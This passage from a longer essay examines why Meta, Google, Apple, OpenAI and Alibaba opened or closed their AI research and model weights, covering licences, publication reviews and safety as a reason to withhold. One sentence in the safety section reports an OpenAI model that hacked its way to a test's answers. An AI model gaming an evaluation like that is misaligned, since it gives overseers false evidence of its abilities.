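By then Zuckerberg had reorganised Meta's AI work. Llama had met a "middling reaction" from users and in independent rankings, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) describes a multibillion-dollar overhaul intended to keep pace with rivals. Zuckerberg hired Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of the data company Scale AI, to lead a new team of highly paid researchers called Meta Superintelligence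 Labs.

The timing makes openness an unlikely explanation for that hiring. Meta was still releasing weights in early 2025 and FAIR was still publishing, but Zuckerberg evidently didn't think this would attract the people he wanted, and he spent heavily to get them. Many of them joined at about the time he was telling the public that Meta would be more selective about what it released. Some may have expected to publish anyway, but they had less reason to feel deceived if they couldn't.

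### The extra review of FAIR's papers

In autumn 2025, The Information reported that Meta had begun to require additional review of FAIR's research before publication. Six people familiar with the matter said some members of FAIR saw this as a new restriction on their freedom to share work outside the company. The reporters linked the change to Meta's efforts to get FAIR to contribute more to products and spend less time on sharing research, which can help competitors.

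LeCun, then FAIR's chief scientist, was upset enough to tell colleagues in September that perhaps he should quit the post, according to two of the people. The review was probably not his only grievance, since The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules* attributes his thoughts of resigning partly to Meta's choice of Shengjia Zhao as chief scientist of Meta Superintelligence Labs.

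This is the closest Meta has come to a direct conflict between researchers' norms and commercial interest. Leaders had a business reason to restrict publication, and staff, including the lab's founder, objected. There is no public sign that Meta withdrew the rule. If researchers' norms had been sustaining Meta's policy of openness, we'd expect at least a visible compromise.

The evidence has gaps, however. An additional review is much less restrictive than a ban, and the reviewers may have approved nearly everything. LeCun complained to colleagues, but it is unclear whether Zuckerberg ever took his complaints as a threat. Meta may also have made a concession that journalists never learned of, such as a promise to finish reviews within a week.

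LeCun's bargaining position had worsened too. He had openly rejected large language models as the way forward for AI, while Meta was spending billions on them. He may have been hard to replace as a scientist, but his departure would not have delayed the next flagship model by much. The earlier example of researchers worth $50 million a year suggests that a lab loses little commercially by letting a famous researcher go once he is no longer worth that much to it. LeCun left Meta around the end of the year.

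### What FAIR still publishes

FAIR survived the reorganisation, and Meta still releases some research models. Baseten, a company that runs AI models for customers, names FAIR and Meta Superintelligence Labs as organisations through which Meta develops AI. It lists DINOv3, which analyses images, and Segment Anything 3, which picks out objects in images and video, among Meta's current models. Meta released DINOv3 in August 2025, shortly before the dispute over the review, and Segment Anything 3 in November, after it, so the stricter regime did not stop Meta from releasing the weights of vision models.

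These releases come with conditions. Meta has no single licence for its models, and DINOv3 has a separate commercial licence. Meta has not said publicly what the additional review of papers checks for, how long it takes or how often it ends in refusal, and a list of FAIR's recent papers would not show this.

Meta has also kept giving away programming tools. In April 2026, the month Meta launched its first closed flagship model, the foundation that oversees PyTorch took in Helion, Meta's language for writing fast code for AI chips, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). Such tools improve when outsiders use them, and they reveal little about how Meta trains its best models.

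Meta first became less open with work close to its main product, as the commercial explanation predicts. It closed its chatbot model but kept its vision models and chip software open. This also fits a weaker version of the norms explanation, in which researchers can protect openness only where management doesn't mind. In practice, the two explanations would be hard to tell apart.

### Muse Spark and Meta's first paid model

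Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, on 8 April 2026. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), the public could use the model only on Meta's website and in its app, while selected partners got private access to an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Fortune (2026) pointed out that this made Muse Spark even more proprietary than rivals' models, which were available to any paying developer.

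In its launch post, Meta wrote that its new methods could match the capabilities of Llama 4 Maverick, its previous model, with less than a tenth of the computing power. It credited better model design, training methods and choice of data. But it gave no details that would let another lab achieve the same saving, which makes the post an advertisement by LeCun's standard of reproducibility.

The post gave no reason for keeping the weights closed. Ars Technica reported that Zuckerberg wrote on Threads that the Muse family would include open-source models in future. Meta's shares rose 6% that day, though investors may have been reacting to the model's quality rather than to the closed weights. *Life After Llama* reports that Muse Spark scored 52 on an index of ten benchmarks compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis, which put it fourth, five points behind the two leaders.

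The commercial explanation doesn't quite fit Meta's decision to keep the model closed. Meta wasn't yet selling general access to the model, so releasing the weights would not have reduced its sales. It was also still behind the leading labs, and being behind had apparently been one of Zuckerberg's reasons for releasing Llama in 2023.

On 9 July Meta opened the API for Muse Spark 1.1 to developers in general. Quartz (2026) reports that this was the first time Meta had charged businesses for access to one of its models. The price was $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). Zuckerberg said this was about a quarter of what Anthropic and OpenAI charged for comparable models. Meta was now selling access to its models, which his 2024 letter had said was not its business, and anybody with the weights could have undercut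 even that price. The closure in April looks like preparation for selling access, although Meta didn't describe it that way.

A commercial motive can explain almost any decision after the fact. It can explain why Meta released Llama (it was behind) and why it closed Muse Spark (it was catching up). To be useful, the explanation has to predict which models Meta will withhold. The obvious prediction is that Meta will keep its best model closed, release models that competitors can do little with, and attach conditions to anything in between. The norms explanation instead predicts less internal pressure to release any model in 2026, because LeCun and Joelle Pineau, who had led FAIR until 2025, had both left.

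### The return to open weights

Meta began releasing language-model weights again that summer. The table covers the main Muse language models, from the launch in April to the release of Muse Spark Open in October.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Weights | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Closed | Meta's own products and selected partners |
| 9 July | Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed | Paid access for developers |
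| 10 August | Muse Glimmer | Open | Apache 2.0 licence |
| August | Muse Spark 1.2 | Promised | Released in October in a modified version |
| 2 September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Undecided | No commitment to release |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder | Closed | Meta's most advanced line of models |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open | Open | Muse Model License, with commercial limits |

Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters and can run on a personal computer. Meta trained it by distillation, meaning that it learned from the output of a larger model, Muse Spark. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) notes that Meta had gone more than a year without an open-source release. Glimmer's licence, the standard Apache 2.0, lets people use, change and sell the software with few conditions. Competitors gain little from a model of this size. In Meta's own tests, it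 beat two open models of similar size, from Google and the Chinese company Alibaba, on only half of the benchmarks.

On the same day, Meta promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which Nolan describes as its most advanced model on the market. An immediate release would have been good evidence against the prediction that the best model stays closed. But on 2 September, with those weights still unpublished, Meta launched the stronger Muse Spark 1.3. Wang rated it as competitive with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and better than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at coding. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that Meta had not decided whether to publish the weights of 1.3 but still planned to publish those of 1.2.

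Meta released the weights of 1.2 on 15 October under the name Muse Spark Open. By then 1.2 was no longer Meta's best model, because Muse Wonder had come out three days earlier, and Meta kept that one closed. Wang explained that Meta generally does not open source its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). This is a much narrower commitment than Zuckerberg's 2024 promise to open source AGI.

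Muse Spark Open was still a substantial release. It has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them, or about 5%, for each token. A computer has to store the whole model but does only a small fraction of the calculation its size suggests. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes running it on two high-end Apple desktop computers. PyTorch adds that it has the same base model as Muse Spark 1.3. A base model is the result of the first and usually most expensive stage of training, so Meta gave away something close to the model it had refused to commit to releasing six weeks earlier.

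However, Meta's competitors could already download something better. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) ranks Muse Spark Open behind two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.3, which had been out since August, and Kimi K3, out since July. Anyone who wanted free weights to compete with Meta would have started with those. The release therefore hurt Meta much less than it would have if Muse Spark Open had been the strongest open model in the world, and it still gave Meta the strongest American open model.

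Meta also gave the model extra safety training, because people who download weights can run them without the filters a company puts on its own service. Lambert estimates that this training lowered the model's score on the Artificial Analysis index by about one point. Meta would probably have skipped it if the company were indifferent to misuse. But the extra training doesn't explain why 1.2 was safe enough to release while Meta remained undecided about 1.3, which has the same base model.

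### The commercial limits in the licence

Meta described the Muse Model License as having "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model free of charge. In Lambert's summary, a company that deploys the model needs a separate licence from Meta if its total revenue exceeds $20 million a month. Products built on the model must display "Built with Muse", and users must accept a list of prohibited uses. Companies can use the model for internal research and applications.

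On Lambert's reading, a furniture retailer with sales of $25 million a month would need Meta's permission to use Muse Spark Open in the chat window on its website, even if the chat window earned nothing. The retailer could still let its own staff use the model for internal work. A start-up with sales of $1 million a month could sell a product built on the model without paying, as long as it displayed the label.

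The limit is far stricter than Llama 2's, which excluded Meta's largest rivals in 2023. Very few companies have ever had 700 million monthly users, but many medium-sized companies exceed $20 million a month, or $240 million a year. By 2026, Meta was therefore reserving the right to charge most customers that could afford to pay.

Lambert notes that other developers of open models set similar thresholds so that they can share the revenue of companies that sell access to the models. Meta's licence eases the problem that Liang Wenfeng described to DeepSeek's investors, because Meta would collect part of what a hosting company earned by undercutting it and would still get most of the publicity from releasing the weights.

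How well this works depends on enforcement. No court has tested the licence. Lambert expects many users to ignore it and Meta to pursue only flagrant violations. Almost nobody complied with Llama's similar labelling rule. People may therefore use the model more freely than its terms allow, although a large company with cautious lawyers will probably take the terms seriously.

In his August essay, Zuckerberg defended distillation on the principle that people may learn from anything they can observe. But Meta's own Muse licence does not clearly allow it. The licence's conditions also apply to the model's outputs, and Lambert says this leaves it legally unclear whether developers can safely train other models on them.

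### The reasons Meta gave in 2026

Zuckerberg made his case in a 6,500-word essay published with Muse Glimmer. According to Nolan, he argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, and that American open models were needed to challenge Chinese ones. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* quotes him opposing restrictions on foreign open models, which he said would leave people with worse AI and concentrate power further. Instead, he wanted the US government to loosen the rules on training data and distillation that he thought put American labs at a disadvantage.

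In the October release post, Meta wrote that it wanted everyone to have access to the best models and that open weights help safety research across the field. Kitson reports that Wang also expects open-source AI to dominate, wants it to stay centred in the United States, and would welcome Chinese developers using Muse Spark Open.

Zuckerberg may well believe these public-spirited reasons. His personal conviction could be a third explanation, since he has enough voting power to keep Meta open. But a conviction that the best models should be available to everyone would apply first to Muse Wonder. As Kitson notes, Meta was keeping its own most powerful models secret when Zuckerberg suggested on the *Sources* podcast that it could be dangerous for competitors to do so. His support for openness may be sincere, but it is contingent in the sense used here.

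Outside observers offered more commercial explanations, which don't depend on anyone at FAIR having asked for anything. Nolan suggests that Meta wanted to regain momentum after its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, reassure investors, and make a political case for support from users and government. Constellation Research points out that Meta can give models away because it has its advertising business, while Anthropic and OpenAI need to sell theirs. It also thinks Meta noticed that companies were worried about the rising cost of running AI and wanted more control over the models they used.

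Kitson mentions European law as another incentive, because the EU's AI Act exempts truly open-source models from some documentation requirements. This was probably a minor factor, since the exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risks, and a licence with a revenue threshold may not count as open source.

The dates are the strongest evidence against the norms explanation. Zuckerberg announced a more selective policy in July 2025, and Meta tightened the review of FAIR's papers that autumn, while LeCun, its best-known advocate of openness, was still at the company. By then, Meta Superintelligence Labs had also begun to rebuild its training methods for the model that became Muse Spark. Meta returned to open weights in August 2026, after LeCun had left. If his presence had kept the policy open, we would expect the opposite order. Pineau left in May 2025, before the policy narrowed,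 so that departure fits the norms explanation better, but it can't explain the return to open weights.

Meta is only one company, and the advocates' influence could have outlasted them. Llama gave Meta a reputation among developers, which LeCun helped to create. Without him, Meta might have had no such reputation to try to recover later. Researchers would then have been important to how Meta became open, but that wouldn't mean they could keep it open.

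### New recruits and outside developers

Norms of openness may still have influenced Meta, since LeCun and Pineau were probably not the only people there who cared about them. Meta still has to hire researchers, and many of those it wants presumably prefer a lab that shares its work. Its PyTorch team announced the October release with the words "Meta loves open source", and members of the team may well have argued for the release internally. Meta did not mention recruiting among its reasons for the release, but that proves little, since Ilya Sutskever's view that openness helped OpenAI recruit became public only because of a lawsuit.

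What Meta released makes this reply less convincing. FAIR's staff had complained about restrictions on papers, but Meta's return to openness in 2026 concerned model weights. Meta credited its announcement of Muse Spark Open to Meta Superintelligence Labs and named no individual authors, so the release did little for any one scientist's reputation. If Meta had been trying to satisfy researchers, relaxing the publication review would have been easier and would have addressed their complaint more directly.

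Outside developers are a better candidate. Many of them were disappointed when Meta closed its flagship. Osmani, who writes about software development, described the reaction to a closed Muse Spark as a sense of loss, since Llama had made open weights mainstream. He hoped Meta would reconsider. Hugging Face (2026), the main website for sharing AI models, called Muse Glimmer great news from the pioneers of open language models, and its software could run the model on the first day. Lambert has repeatedly found that Western open models get far more use than Chinese ones of similar size and performance, so Meta could expect a large audience.

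Some of these developers believe in openness on principle, and their criticism may have embarrassed people at Meta. But they influence the company mainly by choosing which models to build on. If they choose Kimi or DeepSeek, Meta loses users, free improvements to its tools and a claim to lead American open AI. The norm of openness then influences Meta through its commercial interest, so it will stop working if developers become less valuable to Meta than the customers it could charge.

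Developers also want different things than FAIR's scientists wanted. They need weights they can download, a licence with acceptable terms, and software that runs the model cheaply. Few need to know how Meta cut its training costs by a factor of ten, the sort of finding a scientist would want to publish and a competitor would most like to read. Meta could therefore give developers everything they ask for without relaxing its review of FAIR's papers.

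## What happened to openness at other labs

Zuckerberg could change Meta's release policy whenever he liked, because Meta had made few commitments that bound him. Other labs had different reasons to be open. Google's researchers had a long custom of publishing, and OpenAI's founders had put their intention to be open in writing. Apple had neither, but it badly needed to recruit scientists, which gave it a reason to be more open.

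### Apple and the cost of secrecy

By 2015 Apple had published no AI papers, according to AppleInsider's *Apple's secrecy hampering AI development, report says*. Apple told its AI staff to lock their offices when they left, and they didn't know what similar teams at the company were doing. 9to5Mac's *Apple’s artificial intelligence work is being hurt by its extreme secrecy* (2015) quotes Richard Zemel, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, calling the company "completely out of the loop".

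Secrecy also seems to have put off recruits, since a scientist who can't publish gradually loses standing in the field. But AppleInsider noted that Apple was still hiring dozens of people, so it probably had trouble hiring only the most sought-after scientists. This fits an early 2016 email to Elon Musk in which Greg Brockman said he thought nobody good was accepting Apple's offers of $550,000.

In October 2016 Apple hired Ruslan Salakhutdinov, an associate professor at Carnegie Mellon University, as its director of AI research. He kept his university post (Vanian, 2016, *Apple Just Hired This Artificial Intelligence Expert*). Less than two months later, he announced that Apple would publish its machine learning research. Fortune (2016) attributes the change to criticism from scientists and Apple's trouble attracting top talent. Engadget's *Apple will publish its AI research* (2016) also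 gives recruiting as the most likely motive. These are journalists' interpretations, but the timing supports them.

Apple is better evidence than any founder's statement that openness helps recruiting, because the company gave up an established ban on publishing. It is weak evidence that openness limits management, because the pressure came mostly from people who had not joined. Existing staff had worked under the ban for years, and there is no public sign that their objections ended it. Candidates can influence a lab by turning it down, but only while the lab needs people it can't attract with money alone.

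Apple became only slightly more open. Its first paper, in December 2016, described a way to make computer-generated images realistic enough to train image-recognition systems. When Salakhutdinov spoke at a conference the following March, Fortune (2017) noticed that he covered the limits of current AI but avoided discussing how Apple used AI in products such as Siri. In 2017 Apple also joined an industry group on good practice in AI research and hosted a machine-learning symposium, both of which BuzzFeed mentions as signs of a more open culture.

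In April 2024 Apple released a family of small language models called OpenELM, with weights and training code. That July it published a technical report on the language models built into its phones, but kept their weights private. Apple still protected its products, as it had in 2016, but by then it let its scientists publish a good deal about them.

### Custom at Google

Google published several hundred AI studies between 2019 and early 2023, according to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*. Nothing obliged managers to keep allowing this, and in early 2023, after ChatGPT had surprised Google, they told researchers that they could publish papers only after Google had had a chance to use the findings in its products. One reason was a concern that Google's papers had helped OpenAI build ChatGPT.

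Google's 2023 rule is more likely to delay a paper when the finding is more useful to the company. A team that finds a way to halve the cost of running a chatbot, for example, has to wait for a product team to consider the method, whereas under the old custom it could send a paper to the next big conference. A rival group may publish the same idea during the wait.

Google DeepMind went further with a six-month publication delay and extra approvals, which became public in 2025. Three former staff said DeepMind was reluctant to release studies that could help competitors or show weaknesses in Gemini, Google's main AI model, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that DeepMind blocked some papers altogether. The company said it was still committed to advancing research while balancing strategic and competitive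 interests.

Nicholas Carlini, who studied security flaws in machine learning at Google for seven years, gave a signed account of the same change. In *Career Update*, a post about moving to Anthropic, Carlini (2025) wrote that approval for papers had become considerably harder to get. Outsiders might have seen no problem, because Carlini's papers kept appearing, but they appeared only because Carlini was willing to push them through "regardless of what the rules say". Part of the dispute was about wording, since Carlini wanted papers free of public-relations language and legal hedging. A company could therefore approve every paper and still make some of them less useful to other scientists by changing the wording.

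Google still gives away the weights of its smaller Gemma models, and Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* puts their downloads at more than 900 million. DeepMind has also given in to pressure from scientists at least once. In May 2024 it published a paper in *Nature* on AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, but withheld the code. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest to the journal. DeepMind soon promised to release the code for academic use. It did so that November and made the weights available to academics who applied.

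The protesters were mostly outsiders, and they had leverage because *Nature* normally expects authors to share code. DeepMind also kept commercial use for itself, so it probably gave up little by conceding. In The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the AI company Iris.ai, doubted that DeepMind would release a project as important as AlphaFold so readily under the 2025 rules.

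### OpenAI's founding statements

OpenAI put more of its commitment to openness in writing. In its launch announcement, which the Future of Life Institute reproduced, the founders wrote that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish" and that OpenAI would share any patents with the world. Its certificate of incorporation, filed in Delaware in December 2015, committed it to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". The wording on publishing and open sourcing did not require OpenAI to release anything in particular.

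On an early page about its mission, OpenAI promised not to keep information private "for private benefit", but expected to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns. The promise limited OpenAI's reasons for secrecy more than the amount it could keep secret. It would be difficult to enforce, because a lab with a commercial motive for secrecy can usually also cite a safety concern.

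OpenAI became less open in stages. In February 2019 it announced the language model GPT-2 but held back the largest version's weights for fear of misuse, then released them that November. In 2020 it published a long paper on GPT-3 but kept the weights private and sold access to the model. In March 2023 it published a technical report on GPT-4 that left out the model's size, the hardware and computing power used, the training data and the training method. OpenAI gave both competition and safety as reasons.

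Ilya Sutskever defended the change in an interview with *The Verge*, calling OpenAI's earlier sharing "wrong". Fox Business quotes him as saying that if AGI is going to be extremely potent, "it just does not make sense to open-source". He had expressed a similar view in a private email in 2016, but researchers who had relied on the launch announcement would have had less warning.

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, under the Apache 2.0 licence but without their training data. Competition looks like the main reason for the return to open weights. In January, soon after DeepSeek released R1, Sam Altman had said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. Two days after the gpt-oss release, OpenAI launched its new flagship, GPT-5, with closed weights.

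### What the Musk verdict decided

Musk's lawsuit might have tested whether OpenAI's founding statements were binding. He first sued in a California state court in March 2024, alleging that the founders had agreed to make OpenAI's technology open source except where safety required otherwise, and not to keep it secret for commercial reasons. He cited GPT-4 as an example of the breach and asked the court to order OpenAI to continue sharing its research with the public. He later withdrew that case and filed a new one in federal court.

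The case that reached trial in 2026 was mainly about money and OpenAI's change from a non-profit into a business. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* lists two claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The first was, roughly, that Musk had given money for a charitable purpose and OpenAI's leaders had used it for something else. SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026) puts his donation at $38 million. To win anything for openness, he would have had to show that releasing technology was part of the charitable purpose.

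The jury never decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and less than two hours of deliberation, nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for bringing his claims. According to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026), they found that he had known of OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that timeliness was the first question on the verdict form and that the jurors' answer ended the case.

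The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day and dismissed the claims as untimely. Michigan Public (2026) quotes her as saying "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding. Fortune (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

Some reports correctly described OpenAI as "not liable", but neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had kept its founding promises, or whether those promises had ever required it to release papers, code or weights. The jury also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped in the alleged breach, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

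The case still shows how hard it is to enforce a promise of openness. Musk was a co-founder and major donor who could afford years of litigation. A researcher who joined because of the launch announcement would have had no donation to base a claim on. A gradual change also makes it unclear when to sue. Four years passed between OpenAI's first decision to withhold GPT-2's weights and the GPT-4 report. Someone who waited to be sure that OpenAI had changed might have missed a three-year deadline that began with the first step, though a court might count each step separately.

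### Alibaba's changing policy for Qwen

Openness was less of a founding ideal at the Chinese company Alibaba, which sells cloud computing and uses its Qwen models to bring in customers. In August 2025 Ye Jieping, a vice-president of Alibaba Cloud, described Qwen as open-sourced at every size and for every type of input, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Alibaba Cloud ramps up efforts in open-source AI* (2025). A month later, Alibaba introduced its first trillion-parameter model but did not release its weights.

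| Date | Qwen model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | First trillion-parameter model | Closed |
| February 2026 | Qwen3.5 (first two models) | One open, one closed |
| April 2026 | Qwen3.5-Omni and Qwen3.6-Plus | Closed |
| By July 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max | Closed |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-27B | Open, Apache 2.0 licence |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | Open for text only, custom licence |
| November 2026 | Qwen4-Max | Closed |
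| December 2026 | Qwen4-35B-A3B | Open |

OODAloop's *Alibaba Unveils Third Closed-Source AI Model in Focus on Profit* connects the April releases to Alibaba's wish to make money from its best models. Digital Today reports that Alibaba said it closed Omni because few developers had downloaded the previous version, which was open. Qwen researcher Chujie Zheng defended the company's priorities on X, writing that the best possible flagship always came first and that releasing smaller, less competitive models was not particularly urgent. Zheng was speaking publicly about an employer, so colleagues may have disagreed in private. Still, researchers may care more about building the strongest model than about who can download it.

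Qwen3.8-Max interrupted the trend. It was the first model in Alibaba's top "Max" tier with downloadable weights, and *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* presents it as an answer to Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot had released a few weeks earlier. Alibaba wrote its own licence for the model. Companies with revenue above $50 million in any 12-month period need a separate licence to sell access to the model or offer an AI work assistant built on it, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* (2026).

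That threshold is lower than Meta's $20 million a month, but it applies to fewer kinds of business. The furniture retailer in the earlier example, which wanted Muse Spark Open for its website's chat window, could probably use Qwen3.8-Max without asking Alibaba. Alibaba was mainly protecting itself from companies that might sell the same service.

Three months later Alibaba closed its flagship again. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, contrasts this with earlier Qwen flagships, but the previous Max model was the only one in that tier that had been open. In December Alibaba released the weights of a small Qwen4 model meant for local use (TechNode, *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context*, 2026). Its policy has therefore settled into roughly the one Meta reached in the same year. The two companies started with very different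 research cultures, which suggests that business considerations mattered more than culture.

### A non-profit mission and an outside foundation

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has stayed open more consistently. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, set it up in Seattle in 2014 as a non-profit. Since 2024 it has released its OLMo language models with their weights, training code, training data and copies saved partway through training. Outsiders can use these to check how an OLMo model learned something, which they could not do with the weights alone.

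A non-profit mission protects openness from shareholders, because nobody is entitled to the profits that secrecy might bring. But the institute's leaders still decide which projects to run and how much to spend on them, and the mission doesn't guarantee them enough money. OpenAI was also a non-profit when it made its promises. OpenAI (2024) said it realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars for computing power. It set up a profit-making arm in 2019.

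Ai2 has avoided that pressure partly by building smaller models. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to its work on open models. This is a lot for a non-profit, but far too little to compete with the largest companies. Nvidia gains when more people run models on its chips, so its support could end if its interests changed. A researcher who moves to Ai2 for openness will probably have less computing power.

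A company can also give up control of a single project. In September 2022, Meta moved PyTorch to a new foundation within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software. Amazon, AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia joined Meta on the board. PyTorch's code was already open for anyone to copy, but the transfer protected the project's name and rules in case Meta changed its mind. It also let rivals contribute without worrying that they were building on a competitor's property.

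Meta still decides how many engineers to assign to PyTorch and which new tools to share, and it has good commercial reasons to share them. The PyTorch project reports that code written in Helion, the chip-programming language that Meta handed over in 2026, ran on AMD's chips as well as Nvidia's, which should make it easier for Meta to switch suppliers. No comparable foundation controls the weights of Meta's Muse models, and Meta writes their licence itself.

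### University posts and employment contracts

Joint university posts protect a researcher more than they protect a company's policy of openness. Salakhutdinov could keep publishing with colleagues at Carnegie Mellon whatever Apple decided, and he had a job to return to. But a university post doesn't entitle anyone to publish work done with a company's data, code or computers, and the company can end its side of the arrangement.

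A contract could give researchers firmer rights. Agreements between universities and the companies that fund their research often give the company a month or two to check for confidential information or patentable inventions, after which the academics may publish. If an AI lab put a similar clause in its employment contracts, a manager could no longer stop a paper by failing to reply. But management would still decide what counted as confidential and which projects got computing power. If the lab broke the clause, a court would probably award money instead of ordering publication, and by then the paper might be out of date.

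Carlini got less formal assurances from Anthropic about being able to do safety research, after more than twenty hours of conversations with staff, from the founders to junior researchers. Carlini understood that Anthropic publishes such research but not its work on training better models and designing products. Carlini admitted to receiving special treatment that others might not get, planned to stay for only a year, and advised readers: "Never trust a company completely." Carlini had also considered founding a non-profit or returning to a university, and we'd expect a researcher with good alternatives to bargain this way. A researcher with only one offer and a visa to worry about could not have asked for as much.

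Labs have also used contracts to limit what researchers make public. In a November 2015 email that OpenAI later published, Altman proposed that OpenAI's bylaws should require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, and that researchers' employment contracts should refer to the rule. The email doesn't mention a right to publish everything else.

DeepMind went further by requiring many of its staff to accept a contract clause that barred them from criticising the company, even after they left. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a discussion about the clause that employees organised and dozens joined. According to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, staff have petitioned managers to remove it. Google says it doesn't plan to enforce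 the clause against people who have left. The company has begun to drop it from new contracts but hasn't changed the old ones.

It is unclear whether the staff's objections caused that change. If they did, they have so far mainly helped people who had not yet joined, much as at Apple in 2016. The clause covers criticism rather than scientific papers, but it also matters for publication, because researchers who object to the blocking of a paper can do little to embarrass the company if they are afraid to mention it in public.

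### Licences that last

A permissive licence on released weights is hard for a later manager to undo. Apache 2.0, which Alibaba used for Qwen3.8-27B and OpenAI for gpt-oss, gives users a perpetual, irrevocable copyright licence as long as they keep to its terms. Alibaba could delete the model from its pages, but anyone with a copy could go on using, altering and distributing it. DeepSeek's MIT licence is similarly permissive, although it doesn't contain the word "irrevocable".

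The protection covers only what a lab has already released. Alibaba released a text-only version of Qwen3.8-Max, while the version it ran itself could also handle images. Old weights also lose value quickly. Stan reports that on one of Alibaba's internal tests, the average cost of a task fell from $4.43 with Qwen3.8-Max to $1.67 with Qwen4-Max, released three months later. Users have a lasting right to the older model, but many will want the new one, which management can offer on whatever terms it likes.

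Researchers who want openness can gain the most just before a release, by arguing for a permissive licence and for including the training code. At a large company, they may have no say even then.

### Safety as a reason to withhold

A lab that withholds a model for safety often has a commercial reason too, so outsiders can't easily tell which reason mattered. Keeping weights closed usually protects sales, so the best evidence of sincerity is a decision that costs the lab money, such as refusing to sell access to a finished model.

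AI companies made some decisions of this kind in 2026. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* recalls that in April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software vulnerabilities that the company would not release it to the general public. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI slowed the development and release of Astra because of the model's hacking abilities, and voluntarily told the White House. Fear of helping competitors can't easily explain either decision. A company may gain some publicity by calling its model dangerous, but that publicity is probably worth less than the sales it gives up. The cost to OpenAI was limited, since it was selling Astra by November.

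OpenAI's history also makes its position more credible. Sutskever had already raised the safety argument in his private email of 2016. In 2025, before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a version to be as harmful as possible in biology and hacking, and found that it still fell short of the company's threshold for high risk. Releasing a model that stayed below a set threshold makes OpenAI easier to believe than a lab that mentions safety only when it withholds something.

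The safety argument for secrecy is weaker for the GPT-4 report. Knowing a model's size or the hardware that trained it would be of little use to a criminal but might help a competitor a lot. OpenAI could reply that helping competitors is dangerous because it speeds up a race towards systems nobody can control. That may be true, but the same argument would justify hiding almost any useful result, so an outsider can't use it to tell caution from self-interest.

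Safety explains even less of the limits on publishing at Google. Its 2023 rule gave product teams first use of new findings, and former staff say DeepMind was reluctant to publish studies that made Gemini look weak. Hiding a model's flaws can make its users less safe. Carlini complained that DeepMind had made it harder to publish security research, which Carlini thought labs should share the most.

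Even sincere caution may achieve little if other companies release similar models. Schneier on Security makes this point about an OpenAI model that hacked its way to the answers of a test. It argues that nothing in the incident required abilities exclusive to OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models. A delay of a few months might still give software companies time to fix the most serious flaws in their products.

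Safety arguments also make it harder for researchers to resist secrecy together. Most researchers in the 2019 survey supported ethical review before publication, and many would presumably accept a delay on ethical grounds but resent one meant to protect sales. A manager who wants to restrict publication for commercial reasons therefore has an incentive to cite safety too, and staff who doubt the explanation may struggle to persuade colleagues who take the danger seriously.

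## What researchers' departures reveal

Researchers who can't stop a lab from becoming more secretive can leave it. When a well-known scientist leaves such a lab, the departure is sometimes a protest, and journalists often present it as one. But AI researchers also change jobs for money, computing power, a better boss or a new idea.

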